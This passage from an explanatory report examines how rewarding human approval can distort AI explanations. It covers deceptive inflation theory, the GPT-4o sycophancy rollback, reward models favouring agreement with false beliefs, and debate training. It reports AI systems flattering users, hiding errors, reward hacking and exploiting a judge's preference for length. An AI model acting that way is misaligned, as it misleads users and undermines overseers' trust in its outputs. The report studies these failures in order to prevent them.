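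Their main theorem covers cases where the behaviour that scores best in training is not actually the best, and the best behaviour does not look best to the rater. In these cases, the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best-behaving agent. The theorem assumes unlimited feedback and raters who always see the same thing when the same thing happens. It also applies to methods such as DPO that do not use a reward model.

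An AI system that explains its own answers could fail in similar ways. It could leave out a hint that decided its answer, much as the agent hides an error. It could also pad a simple explanation with reasons to satisfy a suspicious reader, and longer explanations do persuade people more. The theorem does not show how often either failure happens. It also does not rule out that the behaviour that looks best is the best, which will be true for some explanations.

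Lang and colleagues told the training algorithm exactly what the simulated rater believed about the hidden events. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small test cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the rater's judgements were consistent with several goals, and the agent still hid errors. A developer would rarely know people's beliefs so precisely, but Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about those beliefs do little harm when the judgements are consistent with only one goal.

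### Thumbs up at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals that measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it says users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

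OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users before the release, using measures that included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those results were good. The automated test results were good too, though none of those tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

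The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

Thumbs-up ratings affected both the training and the decision to release. A test based on the same kind of judgement as the reward is bad at catching the reward's flaws, because a model that has learned to please users will also please the users who test it. A developer who trains a model on acceptance judgements should expect its acceptance rate to rise, and needs other evidence that its explanations have improved.

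The episode is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up ratings alone, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated these changes. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In both accounts, users' immediate reactions were a poor guide to how they would feel about the model over time.

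### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how common the problem is, because they measured what reward models favour and then checked whether optimization had the predicted effect. They added a false belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models then scored all of them.

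The reward models favoured the truth on most questions, but on roughly 30 to 40 per cent they gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the false belief than to those that corrected it. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure.

The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. This optimizes for the reward without retraining the model, and drawing more responses makes the optimization stronger. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with the number of responses on questions where the reward had favoured agreement, and fell on the others. This shows that the same reward can make a model more honest on one question and less honest on another.

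After full RLHF training, the model was also more sycophantic overall than before, even though the reward models had scored corrections higher on most questions. A few agreeing responses with very high rewards could produce this result, as in the example of the brilliantly written explanations, but the study did not establish that they did.

Users' own ratings show a related pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. In some, Claude enthusiastically confirmed users' beliefs that people were persecuting them. The most common problem was distorted beliefs, and its severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

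In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Training a model on thumbs-up ratings would therefore somewhat encourage this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. It sometimes scored the response with more potential for harm higher than the alternative.

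This study has the advantage of using real users with real concerns, but it cannot show why they gave the ratings they did. Only some users rate conversations, and they may differ from those who don't. The researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could mislead someone, not whether it had. They also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI system.

Neither study trained a model on whether people accepted explanations. Both concern whole responses, and agreeing with a user is only one way to win approval. The arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment are closer to explanations, but Chandna and colleagues found faults in that experiment. A direct test would be to train a model on votes about its explanations and have experts check how many were sound before and after training.

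Such a test should also compare different groups of voters. Chandna and colleagues accept that feedback from users has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but they think the evidence is weaker for feedback from hired raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that such a difference could arise because people favour responses that match their own beliefs. The bias should then be strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. If this is right, a loan applicant who thinks the bank refused her by mistake will tend to vote for explanations that agree with her. The bank needs applicants' votes to learn whether they find its explanations clear, but those votes could also teach its model to tell applicants what they already believe.

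## Ways to make human decisions a better reward

A bank that trains its model on applicants' votes rewards approval whether or not the explanation is sound. It could instead have people make decisions that have a right answer, and reward explanations that lead them to it. It could have specialists check some of the explanations that applicants accepted, or have a second AI system argue against each explanation before anyone votes. It could also reward only explanations that people with opposing views accept.

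### Rewarding correct decisions

Shu and colleagues' method, HD-RL, trains a model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions, so its target is close to decision value. The method builds on their experiment with AI-written texts, in which people did hardly better than guessing. The human texts were Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 summarized each post and then wrote a new one of about the same length from the summary, so every human text had an AI counterpart on the same subject.

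Each explanation was a list of two to six hints, such as "Look for em dashes," with no verdict. Three commercial models wrote explanations for every text, and the researchers kept the two that differed most. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 texts. They recognized 61.2 per cent of the human texts but 41.2 per cent of the AI texts, so the hints may have made AI writing look human.

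Shu and colleagues used the decisions to train a simulator, which serves as the reward model. Given a text and an explanation, it estimates the probability that a person would answer "AI". It correctly predicted 71.0 per cent of individual decisions about texts that were not in its training data. People often disagree about the same text and explanation, so always predicting the majority's answer would have been right only 72.9 per cent of the time. This upper limit is a rough estimate, since only about four people saw each pair. A simulator given the text without the explanation reached 60.8 per cent, so the explanations affected people's answers.

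If *q* is the simulated probability that a person decides correctly, the explanation's reward is 1 + ln *q*, with a minimum of −5. The reward is 0.89 when *q* is 0.9, 0.31 when it is 0.5, and −1.30 when it is 0.1. The penalty for an explanation that misleads nearly everyone is therefore much larger than the reward for an excellent one. The developer also subtracts small penalties for length and for drifting from the starting model.

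During training, the model writes eight explanations of the same text, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A person's chance of deciding correctly without an explanation is the same for all eight, so ranking them by reward also ranks them by decision value, as far as the simulator can predict it.

Shu and colleagues then tested the trained model's explanations on 693 new people, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 new texts. Each person saw explanations from one of four models, each trained differently. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct decisions, adjusted for differences between texts and between participants.

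| What the training rewarded | Human texts | AI texts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, simulated from people's decisions | 66.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 |
| Correct decisions, simulated from a language model's decisions | 61.8 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| The model's own correct verdicts | 61.0 | 48.1 | 54.6 |
| An AI judge's preferences | 57.6 | 44.3 | 51.0 |

The top two rows give the most useful comparison, because the two methods differed only in whose decisions the simulator had learned from. Using real people's decisions instead of a language model's raised accuracy by 8.6 points. The language model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, was right 76.4 per cent of the time when it saw the original explanations, compared with 51.3 per cent for the volunteers. A simulator built from the model's decisions learns what helps a reader who can already recognize AI writing.

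### Hints that give away the answer

The comparison with preferences is weaker than it looks because Qwen, rather than people, chose between the explanations. It picked the one it rated more useful for telling AI texts from human ones, and for AI texts it picked explanations focused on human-sounding features 83.6 per cent of the time. People might have chosen differently, so the 51.0 per cent does not show what training on human acceptance would achieve. The preference method also used a different training algorithm from HD-RL and never used the correct answers, which were part of HD-RL's reward.

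The trial also had no group without explanations. The volunteers' 51.3 per cent can't serve as a baseline, because they saw explanations too, and those may have lowered that figure. HD-RL's explanations were better than the three alternatives, but the study can't show whether they were better than no explanation, or by how much.

The wording of an explanation may also reveal the answer. For an AI text about a student's final project, HD-RL's hints included "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals". For a human text about unemployment, they included "grammatical awkwardness". A reader can guess the answer from these phrases without checking the text for the features. The volunteers' accuracy on AI texts was 65.3 per cent when the explanation focused on features associated with AI, and 37.3 per cent when it focused on features associated with people.

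The model may therefore have learned to work out who wrote a text and hint at the answer in its explanation. People would decide more accurately, but only by following a disguised recommendation, which would mislead them whenever the model was wrong. Researchers could test for this by removing the quotations from the explanations and showing people what remains, without the texts. If people could still guess the answer, the wording would be revealing it.

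A plain recommendation would probably have been more accurate, since the model that Shu and colleagues trained to give its own verdict was right 85.7 per cent of the time in tests, much more often than any group of people in the trial. The researchers withheld verdicts because they wanted people to examine the text and decide for themselves. This makes sense if people need to keep control of the decision, but a reward for correct answers does not measure how much control they keep.

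Training with HD-RL also requires the right answer for every case. Shu and colleagues knew who had written each text because they had built the dataset, but a bank with no repayment records for the applicants it refused could not calculate the reward for explanations of those cases.

The simulator adds another risk, because training can lead the model to write more of the explanations that the simulator wrongly predicts will help. The trial with new people was therefore essential, and a developer who kept training would need to keep collecting decisions about the latest explanations. Even a perfect simulator would reward an unfaithful explanation that led people to decide correctly.

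### Auditing accepted explanations

When the right decision is unknown, a specialist may still be able to check whether an explanation is sound. Checking every explanation would be expensive, but a bank could check a random sample of the ones applicants accept and penalize the model for any that are unsound.

Suppose an accepted explanation again earns 1 and a rejected one −1. The model can also earn 0 by declining to explain and passing the case to a loan officer, much as REX does with poorly explained predictions. If applicants accept an unsound explanation 60 per cent of the time, it earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so training favours giving it over declining.

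Now suppose a credit specialist audits a quarter of the accepted explanations and always recognizes an unsound one, which then scores −*c* instead of 1. Out of 100 unsound explanations, applicants reject 40, the specialist catches 15, and 45 still score 1. The average score is 0.45 − 0.15*c* − 0.40, or 0.05 − 0.15*c*, so declining scores higher when *c* is greater than one third.

More generally, if applicants accept a fraction *p* of unsound explanations and the specialist audits a fraction *r* of the accepted ones, declining pays better when

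*c* > (2*p* − 1) ÷ (*pr*) − 1

The table shows how quickly the necessary penalty grows when unsound explanations are more convincing or audits are rarer.

| Unsound explanations that applicants accept | Audit 25% | Audit 10% | Audit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 75% | 1.7 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 7.9 | 16.8 |

Large penalties make training erratic, because a few audits can outweigh hundreds of votes. They also make the specialist's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a sound explanation is hard to follow and only 55 per cent of applicants accept it. Without audits, its average reward is 0.1. With 5 per cent audits, a penalty of 16.8, and a specialist who wrongly fails a fifth of sound explanations, its average reward falls to almost 0. Training then no longer favours explaining a difficult case over declining to.

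The specialist can also miss unsound explanations. Catching only half of them has the same effect as auditing half as many, so the penalty in the first example would have to exceed 1.7 instead of one third. If the specialist finds an unsound explanation as convincing as the applicants do, no penalty will help. The audit therefore has to use evidence that the applicants don't have. To check an explanation of the model, the bank could change the features the explanation lists and see whether the risk score moves.

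Later events can provide that evidence too. Suppose the bank tells an applicant to make no new credit inquiries for six months, and she follows the advice and applies again. If the bank then refuses her for a reason that already applied the first time, the first explanation was at best incomplete. But this kind of audit takes months, and it covers only applicants who follow the advice and reapply.

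Audits also work only if the model can distinguish, at least roughly, its sound explanations from its unsound ones. Suppose half of its explanations are sound, applicants accept 80 per cent of those, and the specialist always passes them, so that sound explanations earn 0.6 on average. A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds can only explain every case or decline every case. With an audit rate of one quarter and a penalty of 1, explaining every case still earns 0.25 on average, so the unsound explanations continue. Once the penalty exceeds about 4.3, declining every case earns more, and applicants get no explanations.

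Regardless of their effect on training, random audits show roughly what share of accepted explanations are unsound, which votes cannot. If the specialist fails 50 of 250 audited explanations, the bank can estimate that the specialist would fail about 20 per cent of all accepted explanations, with a 95 per cent interval from about 15 to 25 per cent. By tracking this figure, the bank would notice if its acceptance rate and its share of unsound explanations were rising together.

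### Letting a second system object

A reader might catch more unsound explanations if someone else pointed out the weaknesses. Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, an early essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a consumer who needs help from finance professionals. The professionals know far more than she does and don't care whether she chooses well, but she controls what they earn. She could ask one for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whoever is more persuasive.

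A rival adviser has a strong incentive to point out weaknesses in a recommendation that a lone adviser would want to leave out. In the loan case, one AI system might explain that the bank refused the applicant because of her credit inquiries. A second could reply that changing the number of inquiries hardly changes her risk score.

Christiano saw several ways this could fail. AI systems may be good at a task but bad at explaining it, and their reasoning may be much stranger to us than a human expert's. Tests with human experts may also be too encouraging, because people tend to follow the norms of polite argument and may not be very good at deception.

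Researchers now usually call the method debate and test it with two language models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, one copy argued for an answer picked at random. Participants could question the systems in both cases. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a session with a single copy.

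Their results also show how each arrangement would work as a reward. In the table, a system gets a reward of 1 when the person's final answer agrees with it and −1 when it doesn't.

| | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed with a system defending the right answer (%) | 84 | 70 |
| People agreed with a system defending the wrong answer (%) | 63 | 30 |
| Average reward for defending the right answer | 0.68 | 0.40 |
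| Average reward for defending the wrong answer | 0.25 | −0.40 |

A single adviser would get a positive reward for defending a wrong answer, while a debater would get a negative one. Debate also nearly doubled the difference between the rewards for defending right and wrong answers, from 0.43 to 0.80. Some of that difference comes from people's prior knowledge, since they were right more often than not before hearing any arguments. But when people started with the right answer and a single adviser argued against it, about half of them abandoned it.

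In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

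The rise in accuracy after debate was statistically significant, but it started from below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The percentages imply that about 92 people took part in that experiment, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 47 to 68 per cent around the final 57.6 per cent. The debates helped, but they may have left people little better than guessing. Using their decisions as a reward would then favour the right answer only slightly.

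Carro and colleagues found two ways to get a stronger signal from the same debates. When they combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to 65.3 per cent. Individual answers were right 74.0 per cent of the time when people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could reward debaters only when the judges were confident, but would have to discard many of the judgements. Having the judges discuss the debate did not help, as their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

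Debaters can also win by exploiting judges' weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports experiments in which some debaters appealed to a cognitive bias, and most judges sided with them. Only eight judges based their decisions on inconsistencies in the debate. Two of them chose the debater who appealed to a bias, compared with 119 of the other 188 judges. Just 13 of 194 written responses alluded to a bias, and those judges sided with the biased debater about as often as the rest. Eight people are too few to prove that attending to logic protects a judge, but the result suggests that a critic should point out specific contradictions instead of warning people in general terms.

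A critic must also know something that the judge does not. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate helped more reliably when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not see. To challenge an explanation of the model, the critic would need the results of a feature-removal test or some other access to the model's workings. Otherwise the two systems could only argue about whether the explanation sounds right.

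### Training against a critic

These experiments tested whether debate improves people's judgements, but no model was trained on the results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate, using mathematics problems and an AI judge. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote a solution, and another wrote a critique. A weaker model read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. If six votes supported the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

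Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver kept most of its gains. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when the reward came from an answer key.

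The two-point gain is small, but the stability could matter more. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. If a method keeps accuracy steady, the stopping point matters much less.

In early runs, the critic also wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this with a limit of up to 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit can stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They think a model trained in debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts what the model can do.

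The judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, so a solution with bad reasoning and a correct answer could earn the full reward. To improve explanations, a developer would have to ask the judge about the explanation itself, and would then lose the easy check that mathematics provides.

An AI judge worked in this experiment, but one may not be able to replace people elsewhere. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A wider gap in ability between a judge and the system it supervises could also weaken debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger. Christiano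 worried about this, although he expected unfamiliar reasoning to be a bigger problem than superior ability.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

People also object to each other's mistakes, even without an AI critic. If a text flatters one group's beliefs, members of another group will often see the problem. X's Community Notes is the largest system that uses this to judge explanations.

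Its rule is not a simple majority vote. The system uses each person's past ratings to estimate their viewpoint, which in practice corresponds closely to political leaning. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the system treats it as approximately

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates each note's helpfulness and slant by finding the values that best fit all the ratings, and a note appears publicly if its helpfulness is high enough. Support from only one side is mostly attributed to the note's slant, which doesn't count towards its helpfulness score.

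Suppose 70 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning people rate two notes. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right finds the first note helpful, so it gets 70 per cent approval. The second gets 65 per cent approval from each side. A majority vote would favour the first note. If we ignore the baseline and leniency and set the two viewpoints at −1 and 1, the first note's ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.5 with a strong slant to the left, and the second's fit a helpfulness of 0.65 with no slant. The second note therefore ranks higher.

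Requiring approval from people with different views can improve a reward when those people make different mistakes. Suppose approval scores 1 and rejection scores −1, and members of each of two groups accept 80 per cent of sound explanations and 60 per cent of unsound ones. If one person judges each explanation, an unsound one scores 0.2 on average. If one person from each group must approve, and their mistakes are unrelated, an unsound explanation passes 36 per cent of the time and scores −0.28 on average, while a sound one passes 64 per cent of the time and scores 0.28. But if the same fluent writing misleads both groups, they may accept the same unsound explanations, and requiring both to approve gains nothing.

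Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested how AI-written notes do under this rule. From November 2025 to January 2026, their system published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. On average, the AI notes received a higher share of helpful ratings from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters alike. Raters also tended to describe them as less biased and better sourced.

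The AI notes did better overall, but their advantage was larger among neutral and left-leaning raters. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between notes and between raters, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among these raters on the 0-to-1 scale. They scored only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters, which is little evidence that this group preferred them.

A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public (13.1 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent of the human notes). Li and Bakker think the main reason is timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, the human note usually came first and had more time to collect ratings. The scoring system pulls a note's helpfulness score towards zero when the note has few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the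 AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 compared with 0.18), and the shares of AI and human notes that would have reached the public no longer differed significantly.

Miller and colleagues also report that the number of notes passing the test and reaching the public each day rose by 86 per cent in the first year or so after AI writers joined. Of the posts with a public note in June 2026, 42 per cent had only AI-written proposals. Human raters still decide which notes become public, but they increasingly choose among notes written by AI systems that have learned from their past choices.

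A system with this reward can improve its success rate by avoiding difficult subjects. The Community Writer uses a model to skip posts where a note seems unlikely to succeed. The largest stream of posts included 73.4 per cent of the posts for which people had written successful notes, but only 55.8 per cent after the model filtered it. The system therefore skipped about a quarter of the posts in the stream for which a person had written a successful note.

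The rule can also reject a true explanation because one side dislikes it. A model trained to win approval from both sides would learn to leave out facts that divide people, even when those facts are the reason a post is misleading. Similarly, if both applicants and bank staff had to accept an explanation of a refused loan, the model might avoid mentioning a mistake by the bank.

Written suggestions can give a model more information than ratings. De and colleagues analysed volunteers' suggestions for improving AI-drafted notes. The AI system adopted 37.7 per cent of the criticisms of a note's sources, but only 1.2 per cent of the suggestions that mainly expressed a value judgement. Notes improved less when the suggestions came from people with strong political leanings, and almost half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable. Only 40.9 per cent of the people who rated a first draft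 came back to rate the second, so the system often lacked evidence of whether the revision had satisfied the people who objected.

These studies measured how helpful people found the notes but didn't have experts check whether the AI-written ones were accurate. Political disagreement is useful for spotting a slanted account of a public event because each side knows facts that the other may ignore. It is much less useful for checking an explanation of why a bank's model produced a score of 0.62, because applicants on the left and right are equally unable to see inside the model. The bank would have to include people who can test the explanation, such as the developer or an auditor, and their approval would be worth more than an applicant's only if they ran the tests.
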